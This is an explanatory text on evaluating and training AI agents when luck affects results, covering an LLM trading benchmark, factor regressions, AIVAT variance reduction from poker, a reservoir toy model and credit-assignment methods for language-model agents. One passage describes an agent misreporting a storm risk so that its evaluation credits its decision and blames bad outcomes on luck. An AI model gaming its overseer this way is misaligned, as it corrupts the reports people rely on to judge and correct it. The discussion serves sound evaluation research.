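*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) presents rta-bench-1, a benchmark for finding out where an agent's return comes from. It replays three periods of the US stock market: the rise from January to November 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The agent starts with $100,000 and chooses among 56 large companies. It makes decisions after every fifth trading day, can hold up to ten stocks, and can't borrow or bet on falling prices. Its orders go through at the next morning's opening price, with trading costs.

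The agent sees only headlines published before the market closed that day. Many earlier simulations matched news to prices by date alone, so an agent trading at the 4 p.m. close could already read the evening's headlines. Wang measures the effect using a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date and trades were made at the close, but lost 0.067% per trade with the correct times and trades at the next opening.

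Agents can also know about the future from memory. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models, could recall much of how individual stocks had moved in 2022 without seeing any data. Wang therefore ran the periods both with real names and "blind", with company names, dates and price levels disguised. The benchmark also checks for leaks by replaying each agent's recorded replies in markets where everything after a certain day is random. If this changes anything the agent saw before that day, information about the future has leaked. When the chosen day was one on which the agent made decisions, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted.

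The same concern applies to longer simulations. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) describes eight agents that beat both a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds and the bank's own rule-based model. The best agent gained 0.7 percentage points more per year than the 60/40 portfolio over 20 simulated years, according to 李's Chinese news report *AI基金经理更厉害？*. JPMorgan warned that this doesn't show a lasting ability to beat the market. If the agents' models were trained on text about those 20 years, part of the gain could also come from memorized information.

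Wang's main analysis covers 91 runs of six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It splits each run's daily return, above what short-term government debt paid, into five parts and a remainder:

return = alpha + *b*₁ × market + *b*₂ × size + *b*₃ × growth + *b*₄ × momentum + noise

The four factors are returns that an investor can get without picking individual stocks well. *Market* is the return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, minus the return on government debt. *Size* is the return of small companies minus that of the fund, and *growth* is the return of the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 minus that of the fund. *Momentum* is the return of recent winners among the 56 stocks minus that of recent losers. The numbers *b*₁ to *b*₄ measure the agent's exposure to each factor. *Alpha* is the average return that the factors don't explain, which might come from skill.

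The second test evaluates individual decisions. For each purchase or sale, Wang replaced the stock 1,000 times with a random one from the same sector on the same day. If the agent has no skill, the percentile rank of its actual result among the random results should average 50.

### What the benchmark found

Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random seed that set the disguised names, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run is weak evidence of which model is better.

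None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78% of the return. The table compares the models' average returns in the blind runs with three baselines.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | All 56 stocks equally | Trend-following rule | Six models, worst to best |
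|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +12.1% | +11.4% | +19.0% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −12.4% | −5.9% | −8.4% to +1.4% |
| 2020 | +17.2% | +40.1% | +67.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |

All six models beat the index in 2022, mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, lost 3.7% on average, with a market exposure of 0.29. A portfolio with 29% in the index fund and the rest in cash would have lost about 5.4% before interest. So about 13 points of Luna's 15-point advantage over the index came from owning fewer shares.

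The decisions had a mean percentile rank of 54. If the runs were independent, chance would move that average by about three points either way, so 54 is compatible with no skill. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected by chance in each group.

The random choices matter because the index is a weak baseline here. The 56 stocks are today's largest companies, so they did well in the past. Twenty days after a trade, the stocks the agents bought had beaten the index by 1.01% on average, but the stocks they sold had also beaten it, by 0.94%. The first result is statistically significant and would look like skill on its own. Random stocks from the same list share this advantage over the index, so comparing the agents' choices with random ones removes it.

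Market and style exposure can also explain a much larger return. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test on Chinese stocks from 2024 to April 2026 in which one model gained 85.3% while the index gained 36.9%. Wang cites that study's finding that most of the agents' earnings came from these exposures.

### What remains open

A single run of rta-bench-1 could easily miss a real advantage. The estimate of alpha from one run has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent with a true alpha of 5%, which would be excellent for a fund manager, would produce a significant result only about one time in ten. The average over all runs is much more precise, and it makes a substantial advantage shared by all these agents unlikely. It doesn't rule out a small advantage in a particular model, especially since the three Claude models had only one seed per period.

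The six models ranged from a small open one to mid-sized commercial ones, so stronger models might do better. Each agent also decided in a single call to the model, without tools or a long memory. Wang notes that the results don't cover small companies, whose prices react to news more slowly, or agents with private data. An agent that trades within minutes of a headline might also do better, although such trades showed no measurable gain in a short test.

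The regression can also err in the other direction, leaving a significant alpha that isn't skill. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) summarises a study by Steven Edwards, who combined the stock picks of 100 simulated investors. The combined portfolio had a statistically significant alpha of 9.65% a year. QuantPedia still attributes it to the period, because the picks were mostly very large technology companies when enthusiasm for AI was raising their prices. Standard factors may not capture such a specific bet.

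### Choosing a reference policy

The overseer should fix the reference policy before seeing any results. Wang ran five textbook trading rules alongside the agents, and in 2026 the rules' returns ranged from −6.5% to +19.0%. Someone who picked the baseline afterwards could make almost any agent look good or bad. The same problem weakens Wang's finding that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent. That rule was the best of the five in 2026 and 2020, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand. In 2026, most of the models did better than the other four rules.

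Picking the winner afterwards creates the same problem among agents. If 20 agents have no skill and their returns vary by luck with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of them will be about 9 points above average. The top agent should therefore be compared with the best of 20 random ones. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared each of 8,249 start-up investors with random portfolios that had the same number of deals from the same years, industries and regions. Even the most successful investors did no better than random selection would predict for someone of their rank. The study measured success by how much money a company raised in its next funding round, which is only a rough guide to profit.

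The reference policy must also face the same conditions as the agent. For a trader, this means the same days, the same list of stocks and the same costs. At the reservoir, it means the same nights and the same limits on how fast the gates can open. If the agent has better radar than the reference policy, the comparison measures the combined effect of the radar and the agent's decisions. To judge the decisions alone, the overseer should give both the same forecast.

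The reference policy should also carry the same risk as the agent. An agent that holds half its money in cash should be compared with a portfolio that does the same. For the reservoir, the overseer could choose a rule that keeps the same average water level as the agent. An agent that keeps the reservoir fuller than the rule would will save water in most years, but the added flood risk may not show up in its results for a long time.

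## Subtracting luck from an agent's result

An overseer can compare the agent's results with those of a reference policy, but the agent's results still depend partly on luck. An overseer who knows the odds at each stage can split a result exactly into a part due to the agent's decisions and a part due to what happened afterward.

### Splitting one result

Costs count as negative results. Let *V* be the expected final result if the reference policy makes every decision from now on. Let *Q* be the expected final result just after the agent takes a particular action, if the reference policy makes every later decision.

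The expectation starts at *V*₀. The agent's first action moves it to *Q*₀, and the weather then moves it to *V*₁. A second action moves it to *Q*₁, and so on until nothing is left to happen and *V* equals the actual result. Adding up these moves gives

result = *V*₀ + (*Q*₀ − *V*₀) + (*V*₁ − *Q*₀) + (*Q*₁ − *V*₁) + (*V*₂ − *Q*₁) + …

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel and only the actual result is left. Grouping the moves by their cause gives

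result = *V*₀ + sum of (*Q* − *V*) over the agent's actions + sum of luck terms

The advantage, *Q* − *V*, measures how much better or worse an action is, on average, than leaving the choice to the reference policy. Developers also use it to train agents. A luck term is the next *V* minus *Q*, which measures the change due to chance after the action.

Suppose the reservoir agent holds water back at a 20% storm risk and no storm comes. Its result is 0, which looks 14 better than the average result of always releasing. But holding had an expected result of −20, so the decision was 6 worse than releasing, and the agent had 20 units of good luck.

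| | Hold, no storm | Hold, storm | Release, no storm | Release, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* at the start | −14 | −14 | −14 | −14 |
| Decision (*Q* − *V*) | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Luck | +20 | −80 | +4 | −16 |
| Result | 0 | −100 | −10 | −30 |

The luck terms average zero because *Q* is the average of the possible next values of *V*, weighted by their probabilities. After holding, the average luck term is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0, and after releasing it is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. The agent acts before the weather plays out, so its choice of actions can't change this average, as long as the probabilities reflect everything the agent knew.

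Luck can also come in stages. If a forecast at midnight, when it is too late to release, cuts the storm risk from 20% to 5%, the agent gets 15 units of good luck then and another 5 if the night stays dry.

Removing luck greatly reduces the data an overseer needs. The nightly result of holding has a standard deviation of 40 units, so an overseer using only raw results would need about 180 independent nights before the shortfall of 6 was twice its standard error. With the split, the overseer can see the shortfall on the first night, but only because they know the exact odds and costs.

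### Corrections that work with rough estimates

Poker researchers faced the same problem without exact values. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than nine big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of winnings). Professionals consider that margin huge, yet Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) point out in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

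The organisers had already tried to reduce luck by dealing the same cards again with the seats reversed, using a second player in another room. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls the improvement modest. The method evens out the cards dealt but not how the players then play them.

Statisticians have a more general tool called a control variate, which Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, describe in this form:

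adjusted result = result − *c* × (*w* − average of *w*)

Here *w* is something that tends to rise and fall with the result and has a known average, such as the estimated value of a player's cards, and *c* is a constant. Subtracting *c* times the difference between *w* and its average removes noise without changing the average result. The best choice of *c* leaves a share 1 − *r*² of the variance, where *r* is the correlation between *w* and the result. A correlation of 0.95 would leave about a tenth of the variance.

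The estimates behind *w* don't have to be right. Suppose the overseer knows that the storm risk is 20% but thinks a storm after holding would cost 60, when it really costs 100. The overseer's estimate of *Q* is then −12, which wrongly makes holding look better than releasing. The estimated luck is +12 on a dry night and −48 on a stormy one. Subtracting these amounts from the real results of 0 and −100 gives −12 and −52, which average to the correct figure of −20 over many nights. The subtraction also reduces the standard deviation from 40 to 16.

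A bad enough estimate increases the noise. If the overseer estimated the storm damage at 250, the adjusted results would still average −20, but their standard deviation would rise to 60.

### How AIVAT works

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) applies such corrections throughout a poker hand. For each card dealt, it calculates the average estimated value over all the cards that could have been dealt and subtracts the estimated value of the actual card. It then adds the result to the player's winnings.

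AIVAT makes a similar correction for the agent's own choices. Good poker players vary their actions at random so that opponents can't read them, which makes each action partly a matter of chance. AIVAT can correct for this if the evaluator knows the probabilities the agent uses. It also averages over the private cards the agent might have held. The opponent can't see those cards and would have responded to the same actions in the same way, so one hand also provides information about how the agent would have done with other cards.

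When an agent randomises, its decision is therefore the odds it chooses. Suppose the reservoir agent holds on a random 5% of nights to test its forecasts. When the storm risk is 20%, this lowers its expected result by 0.3 units a night. If the draw comes up "hold", the expected result falls by another 5.7 units, and that further drop is bad luck.

AIVAT adds no bias because each of its corrections averages zero. Wherever a card or action is drawn with known probabilities, AIVAT takes the average estimated value of the possible outcomes, weighted by those probabilities, and subtracts the estimated value of the one that occurs. Over all the games that reach that point, the two are equal on average, however poor the estimates. An opponent can affect how often play reaches that point but not the odds there. The sum of the corrections therefore also averages zero, and Burch and colleagues note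 that a player can't improve its expected score by adapting its play to the method. AIVAT makes no correction for the choices of an opponent whose probabilities are unknown.

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a fairly weak program played against itself.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) |
|---|---|
| Actual winnings | 25.96 |
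| Correcting for the cards only | 21.29 |
| Also averaging over possible private cards | 16.07 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 |

The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so cutting the standard deviation to a third reduces the data needed about tenfold. The value estimates came from a much simplified version of the game that didn't distinguish between most card situations, so there was room to improve them.

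Better estimates of luck removed more of it from the results when the poker program DeepStack played 44,852 games against 33 professionals. According to Schmid, DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per game before any correction, with a margin of error of 220. After correction for luck with AIVAT, the figure was 486, with a margin of 40.

The correction can also change the sign of a result. The poker program Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands against human players, with a standard error of 88. The AIVAT estimate was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. A program that wins on average could easily have a raw loss of that size through bad luck.

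### Larger savings with language models

Evaluating language models at poker is expensive because every hand requires paid computing. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against a very strong poker program and ranked the models by their AIVAT scores. They report that AIVAT cuts the data needed to a tenth, the same saving as in the original AIVAT work.

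Later studies on the same platform report larger reductions in variance. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports a roughly thirtyfold reduction, which makes 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 without the correction. The study gave language models written expert advice for each situation, and GPT-5.5's losses fell from 132 thousandths of a big blind per hand to 57, with reported uncertainties of 25 and 21. Without AIVAT, both uncertainties would have exceeded 100, enough to hide the improvement. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the reduction separately for 15 versions of such agents over 71,439 hands and found a median of 54-fold, with a range of 24 to 86.

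Li, Chen and Huang also show how an overseer who watches a running total could easily mistake luck for a real effect. They simulated 2,000 evaluations of an agent with no real advantage or disadvantage, checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand from the thirtieth onwards, and stopped as soon as it excluded zero. This produced a false finding in 61% of the evaluations. A confidence sequence avoids the problem by using wider intervals that allow for repeated checking.

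With an approximate confidence sequence, raw results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones to reach a precision of one big blind per hand. But in tests on resampled poker results, that sequence gave false alarms for about 12% of the corrected series instead of the intended 5%. With a stricter kind of sequence, the correction reduced the number of hands by a factor of only 1.37, because the sequence's width depends on the largest possible result. The same problem would probably arise with a reservoir, since the worst possible flood costs far more than a typical night.

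### How value estimates can go wrong

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the evaluator chose the value estimates without seeing the results they would correct. Kim and Sandholm violated this assumption by using the public records of Pluribus's games to adjust the estimates so that the corrected scores varied as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other adjustments, they could make any given player appear to be winning or losing, in either case with overwhelming statistical significance.

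An overseer could do the same after a dry night at the reservoir. With the correct storm damage of 100, holding gets an adjusted result of −20. Raising the estimated damage to 200 doubles the supposed good luck and lowers the adjusted result to −40, while setting the damage to zero raises it to 0. The overseer should therefore set the estimates in advance. Li, Chen and Huang prove that the estimates can still be improved during an evaluation if those used to correct each game are learned only from earlier games.

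Poor estimates increased the standard error even when Kim and Sandholm kept the training and test hands separate. On the Pluribus data, one set of estimates, trained on only 1,000 hands at a time, raised it from 88 for raw winnings to 99. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates lowered it to 75. Kim and Sandholm report that this weighting requires 43% fewer hands for the same precision, but that is relative to the unweighted version. Compared with raw winnings, it requires about 27% fewer.

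Such weights can bring bias back if the agent does better or worse on the hands that count for less. That would be a serious risk at a reservoir, where the nights with the most uncertain forecasts may also be the most dangerous.

### When an ensemble supplies the odds

The rules of poker fix the odds that AIVAT uses. Nobody knows the true probability of a storm tonight, so an overseer applying AIVAT to weather has to estimate it, most naturally with an ensemble of forecasts. With estimated probabilities, AIVAT's guarantee no longer holds automatically.

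Suppose again that the agent holds and the night stays dry. The same result splits very differently depending on the true storm risk.

| True storm risk | Average cost of holding | Average cost of releasing | Decision | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 11 | +6 | +5 |
| 10% | 10 | 12 | +2 | +10 |
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | +12.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 14 | −6 | +20 |

If the ensemble gave 20% but the true risk was 10%, the overseer would blame the agent for a decision that was 2 units better than releasing. Collecting data from more nights wouldn't help, because with the wrong odds and the right costs, holding would get the same adjusted result of −20 every night. That result would look perfectly precise, although holding's true average was −10.

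Errors in the estimated costs therefore add noise, which more data can reduce, but errors in the probabilities bias the score however much data there is. The bias equals the error in the probability times the estimated difference in cost between the outcomes, here 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. Rare disasters make this worse because their large costs magnify small errors in probability. If a dam failure would cost 10,000 units, an error of 0.1 percentage points in its probability also shifts the score by 10 units.

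The split deals sensibly with effects that nobody can trace. A good ensemble gives the same chance of a storm three weeks later with the release as without it, so a storm at that point adds nothing to the decision term and counts entirely as luck.

Luck is even harder to subtract in markets because prices depend on other traders. These traders resemble poker opponents with unknown strategies, whose choices AIVAT doesn't correct for. An overseer could treat the whole market's movement as luck, but would have to assume an average return. If the overseer assumes 10% a year and the true average is 5%, an agent that just holds an index fund would get an adjusted return of 10% every year, which is 5 percentage points too high.

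### Checking the odds before judging the decision

The ensemble's probabilities must be well calibrated, especially near the 12.5% threshold, where a small error reverses the verdict. The luck terms provide a further check on calibration, since they should average about zero over many nights. If an agent holds on 100 independent nights when the stated risk is 20% but the true risk is 10%, its luck will average about +10 a night, which is 2.5 times the standard error expected if the true risk were 20%.

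Persistent good luck can also mean that the agent has information the ensemble lacks. Suppose the ensemble gives a 20% chance of a storm every night, but the agent has a perfect storm detector and releases only when a storm is coming. Its average result is −6, 8 better than always releasing. The split would still rate its decisions as 4.8 units a night worse than always releasing, because it counts every correct decision to hold as a mistake followed by good luck.

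The overseer can tell these two explanations apart by comparing the nights when the agent holds with those when it releases. If the ensemble overstates the risk, storms will be rarer than forecast on both kinds of night. If the agent is better informed, storms will be rarer than forecast when it holds and more common than forecast when it releases. In that case the overseer should add the agent's measurements to the ensemble and recalculate the split.

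Someone other than the agent should produce the ensemble that gives the odds, and the overseer should store its output before the result is known. Otherwise, an agent that wanted to hold could report a storm risk of 5%, earn +6 for its decision, and have any storm that followed attributed to bad luck. The agent can supply measurements, but the overseer needs to verify them, since a false reading could also shift the odds.

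Finally, the overseer should work out the verdict for a range of storm probabilities. Holding is worth 10 − 80*p* more than releasing, where *p* is the probability of a storm. If 10 of 50 ensemble members produce a storm, sampling error alone puts *p* between about 9% and 31%, so the decision term could be anywhere from +3 to −15. With 200 storms in 1,000 members, *p* is between 17.5% and 22.5%, and the decision term is between −4 and −8. Holding then looks like a mistake, unless the ensemble has systematic errors. If its past record shows that a forecast of 20% can be off by ten points, the true probability could lie on either side of the 12.5% break-even point, and the overseer shouldn't mark the decision as right or wrong.

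## Training on noisy outcomes: how credit reaches the right action

Luck does more harm in training than in evaluation, because a lucky result in training changes how the agent acts from then on. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before a high reward. Training an agent well therefore depends on credit assignment, which means working out how much each action contributed to a result. Researchers developed the methods below mostly on games, simulators and language tasks, so it is an inference that they also apply to a river or the weather.

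### Why the policy gradient is noisy

A policy gives each action *a* a probability in each situation *x*, written π(*a*|*x*). The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the average reward fastest. The simplest estimate takes one run and adds up, over all the agent's actions,

(gradient of ln π(*a*|*x*)) × (*G* − *V*(*x*))

Here *G* is the total reward after the action and *V*(*x*) is the average total reward from that situation. The update makes the action more likely if *G* is higher than *V*(*x*) and less likely if *G* is lower. Subtracting the baseline *V*(*x*) reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

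*G* includes everything after the action, even events the action didn't affect. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the estimate is still right on average, because unrelated events cancel out over many runs, but typically has high variance.

Suppose the reservoir agent releases water on half of the nights with a 20% storm risk. Its average reward is −17. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of releasing, the gradient of ln π is ½ after a release and −½ after holding.

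| What happened | Probability | Reward minus baseline | Push towards releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, no storm | 40% | +7 | +3.5 |
| Release, storm | 10% | −13 | −6.5 |
| Hold, no storm | 40% | +17 | −8.5 |
| Hold, storm | 10% | −83 | +41.5 |

The average push is +1.5 toward releasing, which is the better choice. But the standard deviation is 14, and the push goes the wrong way on half of all nights. The average reaches twice its standard error only after about 370 nights. If each action also gets credit for the costs of the next nine nights, which it doesn't affect, it takes about 3,700 nights.

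### Asking how likely the action was, given the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turn the usual question around. Instead of predicting what will follow an action, their method learns *h*(*a*|*x*, *y*), the probability that the agent took action *a* in situation *x*, given that it later reached state *y*. If *X*ₖ is the state at a later step *k* and *R*ₖ the reward there, the advantage of an action over the policy's usual behaviour is

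immediate gain + average of the sum of (*h*(*a*|*x*, *X*ₖ)/π(*a*|*x*) − 1) × *R*ₖ

Suppose the river passes its warning mark on 40% of nights after a release and 20% after holding, and the agent releases half the time. Then two thirds of high-river nights follow a release. The ratio is (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, which is a third above 1, so releasing gets a third of the penalty for a high river. A storm three weeks later is equally common after either action, so its ratio is 1 and it adds nothing to the sum. This calculation leaves out discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.

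With a perfect *h*, the method would therefore stop assigning credit at the attribution horizon without anyone setting it. In practice the agent must learn *h* from data. Among 100 runs with a storm three weeks later, for example, the share that began with a release has a standard error of five percentage points. If that share happened to be 55%, the method would wrongly assign a tenth of the blame for the storm to the release.

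Another version uses the total reward *Z* in place of the later state, and gives the action taken a credit of

(1 − π(*a*|*x*)/*h*(*a*|*x*, *Z*)) × *Z*

Harutyunyan and colleagues prove this correct if every possible total could have followed any of the actions. That assumption fails for the reservoir, because only holding can lead to a cost of 0 or 100 and only releasing can lead to a cost of 10 or 30. *h* is therefore always 1 for the action taken. Under the formula, an agent that starts out releasing on fewer than about 41% of nights would learn never to release, although releasing is better.

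Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three very small tasks, averaging 100 runs of each. In one, the agent's first choice decided the final reward, with random rewards in between. The version based on states performed best despite this noise, while the version based on totals did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient. In another, two actions had overlapping random rewards. Both versions beat the policy gradient when the agent could see which state it had reached, but only the version based on totals did so when that state was hidden. The hidden case is closer to the situation of an agent acting on the weather, which never sees most of the atmosphere.

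### Using later information as a baseline

Mesnard and colleagues keep the ordinary policy gradient but replace its baseline *V*(*x*) with *V*(*x*, Φ), where Φ is information that becomes available only after the action. The gradient estimate is still correct on average if Φ is independent of the action given *x*, and they prove that the average of (*G* − *V*)² is then no larger than with the original baseline.

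At the reservoir, Φ could be whether a storm came. The baseline becomes −5 on dry nights and −65 on stormy ones. The average push towards releasing is still +1.5, but the agent now needs about 114 nights instead of 370. Some noise remains because every dry night still favours holding.

The river level in the town the next morning would be a bad choice for Φ, because it depends on the gates. If Φ reveals the action and the storm, the baseline predicts the reward exactly, so the difference between them is always zero and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of "learned helplessness", because the agent treats every result as chance.

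When nobody can say in advance which information is safe, their method learns Φ, a summary of the run produced by a neural network. Training rewards this network for summaries that predict the total reward. A second network predicts the action from the summary, and training penalises the first network whenever that prediction is more accurate than the policy's own probabilities.

In tests, the method was much better at ignoring irrelevant noise. In one game, the agent had to pick up a key early on to open a door at the end for a reward of 1. In between, it collected ten apples worth either 1 or 10 each, at random. A standard method needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, while the new one learned quickly and consistently. But in a simpler task with almost no noise, the new method did worse than the ordinary policy gradient, because Φ still contained some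 information about the action and the method therefore attributed part of the agent's success to chance.

### Hindsight in language-model agents

Both methods predate today's language-model agents, whose developers often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the agent attempt the same task several times, and scores every action in an attempt by how far that attempt's reward is above or below the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these scores match the value of individual decisions, using an agent that answers questions by searching documents. The paper estimated the true value of 1,036 decisions by continuing from each one 128 times. Among decisions that changed the chance of success by at least five percentage points, 31.8% received credit with the wrong sign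 from GRPO.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the hindsight ratio to such agents. The method shows the language model the successful outcome and calculates the probability the model then assigns to each of its earlier actions. Dividing this by the average over the whole attempt gives an approximate ratio. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 66.1% under GRPO to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. *GraphHCA* (2026) still describes estimating *h* as the practical difficulty.

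We can learn little about environmental luck from these results because both simulators are deterministic, as Surio and colleagues note. The approach could reproduce the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey described if it were applied to the reservoir. The agent's action doesn't affect the storm, so the correct ratio is 1. But a language model told that a storm came may well assign a higher probability to a release, only because a release would have been the better choice.

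A more direct method is to return to one decision and try again from there. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model finds the faulty step in a failed attempt, generates several new continuations from that step, and learns from their rewards. Doing this for a reservoir requires a simulator, because a real reservoir can't be reset to an earlier state.

### Giving every attempt the same luck

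When an agent tries again from the same point, chance affects the new attempt differently, which adds noise to the comparison. Common random numbers reduce this noise by using the same random draws in both attempts, as in paired simulations. Surio and colleagues apply this method to the random draws a language model uses to pick its words. They change one decision and reuse the original draws for everything after it. This multiplies the variance of the comparison by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two results caused by the shared draws. The correlation averaged 0.57, and the estimated credit had the wrong sign for 6.9% of decisions, compared with 21.7% for a method with independent draws.

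*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studies chance events in the environment instead. In the paired design, all attempts in a group share one schedule of chance events, such as which tool calls fail. Each event's label combines the tool, the record involved and the number of times the agent has made that request, so chance affects the same request in the same way in every attempt. In the independent design, each attempt has its own schedule.

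Let *E* be the variance between schedules in the average reward, and *P* the average variance within a schedule. The luck share is

*r* = *E*/(*E* + *P*)

For two attempts with rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, the variance of *R*₁ − *R*₂ is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance is zero with independent schedules and *E* with a shared one, so pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 2(*E* + *P*) to 2*P*, a factor of 1 − *r*. For the reservoir agent that releases half the time, *E* is 576 and *P* is 265, so *r* is 0.68. Without pairing, the developer would need about three times as many comparisons for the same precision.

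Making reward comparisons less noisy can make the gradient noisier. In Sakib's counterexample, an agent chooses between a right and a wrong answer with equal probability, in groups of eight attempts, and the grader marks right answers wrong 10% of the time. If the grader's errors are shared across each group instead of independent, the variance of the reward comparison falls from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the gradient rises 2.2-fold, from 0.0026 to 0.0058. A shared error rejects every right answer in the group, so the group provides no training signal. With independent errors, about two thirds of groups have no right answers rejected and most of the others have only one, so nearly every group still moves the policy toward the right answer.

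Sakib also derives exactly when pairing helps with this kind of grading error. Let *g* be the group's gradient without errors, *S*ᵢ the gradient of the log-probability of attempt *i*, *S̄* the group's average of these, and *n* the number of attempts. Pairing lowers the variance only if

average of |*g*|² < average of (1/*n*²) × sum over successful attempts of |*S*ᵢ − *S̄*|²

The condition holds more easily when attempts succeed in many different ways, because their gradients then differ more from one another.

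### What happened in the trial

Sakib tested pairing on a 2-billion-parameter model that handled customer requests in a simulated back office with 13 tools. In one experiment, tool calls failed or misbehaved 25% of the time, and in the other, correct work was marked as wrong 10% of the time. Each experiment compared three paired training runs with three independent ones, and each run had 19,200 attempts. Sakib registered the criteria for success when only one of the runs had finished. Pairing had to raise the average success rate during training by at least 3 percentage points and be ahead in all three comparisons.

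| | Tool faults | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Final success, paired | 66.8% | 89.4% |
| Final success, independent | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| Gain in average success during training (95% interval) | 3.7 points (−0.4 to 7.8) | 0.3 points (−2.9 to 3.3) |
| Registered learning criterion | Missed | Missed |

Under tool faults, the final gain was 5.1 points before rounding, and pairing did better in all three comparisons, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. The experiment still missed its criterion because one comparison was slightly negative when averaged over training. Repeating one paired run from the wrong-grades experiment on different hardware changed its average success by 5 points, more than either average gain in the table.

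The evidence for the mechanism is stronger. Sakib measured the gradient at eight stages of training under tool faults, and pairing lowered its variance by 40–63% at every stage. Under wrong grades, pairing lowered the variance by 21–30%. The luck share under tool faults rose from 0.33–0.38 at the start of training to 0.44–0.53 at the end. When all eight attempts were correct, independent grading errors created a false difference between them in 56% of groups, and paired errors never did.

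Pairing can also leave the agent with no differences in reward to compare. Under tool faults, all eight attempts received the same reward in 52–54% of paired groups, compared with about 13% of independent ones. It isn't clear how much useful information was lost as a result. The trial suggests that pairing can help, but it used one small model and three runs per design, so it doesn't show that agents generally learn faster with pairing.

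### Shared luck wears off in a chaotic system

Pairing two attempts depends on the same chance events occurring in both, even when the agent acts differently. A failed tool call can be labeled and repeated in both attempts, but a storm in a weather simulator cannot, because it emerges from the state of the whole atmosphere. Both attempts can start from the same atmosphere, but pairing helps less as their weather diverges.

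Suppose the developer compares costs over ten nights, with the same luck share of 0.68 on each night. If the attempts had the same weather on all ten nights, pairing would cut the variance of the comparison by 68%. If their weather became unrelated after three nights, pairing would cut the variance by only about 21%.

Surio and colleagues saw a milder version of this. The correlation between paired results was 0.72 for decisions that hardly mattered but only 0.21 for those that mattered most. They warn that divergence compounds in long runs, though their own agents made at most eight searches.

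For an agent that operates a reservoir's gates, the developer can restore the pairing by replaying recorded weather instead of simulating it. Every attempt in a group then faces the same sequence of storms, and only the river and the reservoir respond to the gates. This leaves the average result unchanged as long as releases don't alter how often storms come. It wouldn't work for a trading agent whose orders move prices, because recorded prices would leave out that effect.

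### Exploding gradients

If a simulator consists of smooth equations, a developer can skip trial and error and calculate directly how the final reward changes with the policy's parameters. In a chaotic simulator this calculation usually fails. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces the failure to the term in the formula that gives the effect of an early change on a late state. This term is a product of matrices, one per time step, each describing how a small difference at that step affects the next. If the matrices typically enlarge differences, the product grows exponentially.

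In Lorenz's three-variable system, which has a Lyapunov exponent of 0.906, a small difference grows on average by a factor of about 8,600 over 10 time units and 74 million over 20. A gradient computed through these dynamics is correct, but it describes only the effect of an infinitesimal change. A useful change to the policy is much larger, and its average effect may be modest.

Metz and colleagues found that a simulated four-legged robot's performance, averaged over many random runs, changed smoothly with the policy's parameters, but the variance of the gradient rose exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Averaging over more runs reduces the variance too slowly to offset this growth. They point out that "black box" methods, which try slightly different parameters and compare only the results, can estimate the same gradient with less noise, but these methods work poorly when there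 are many parameters.

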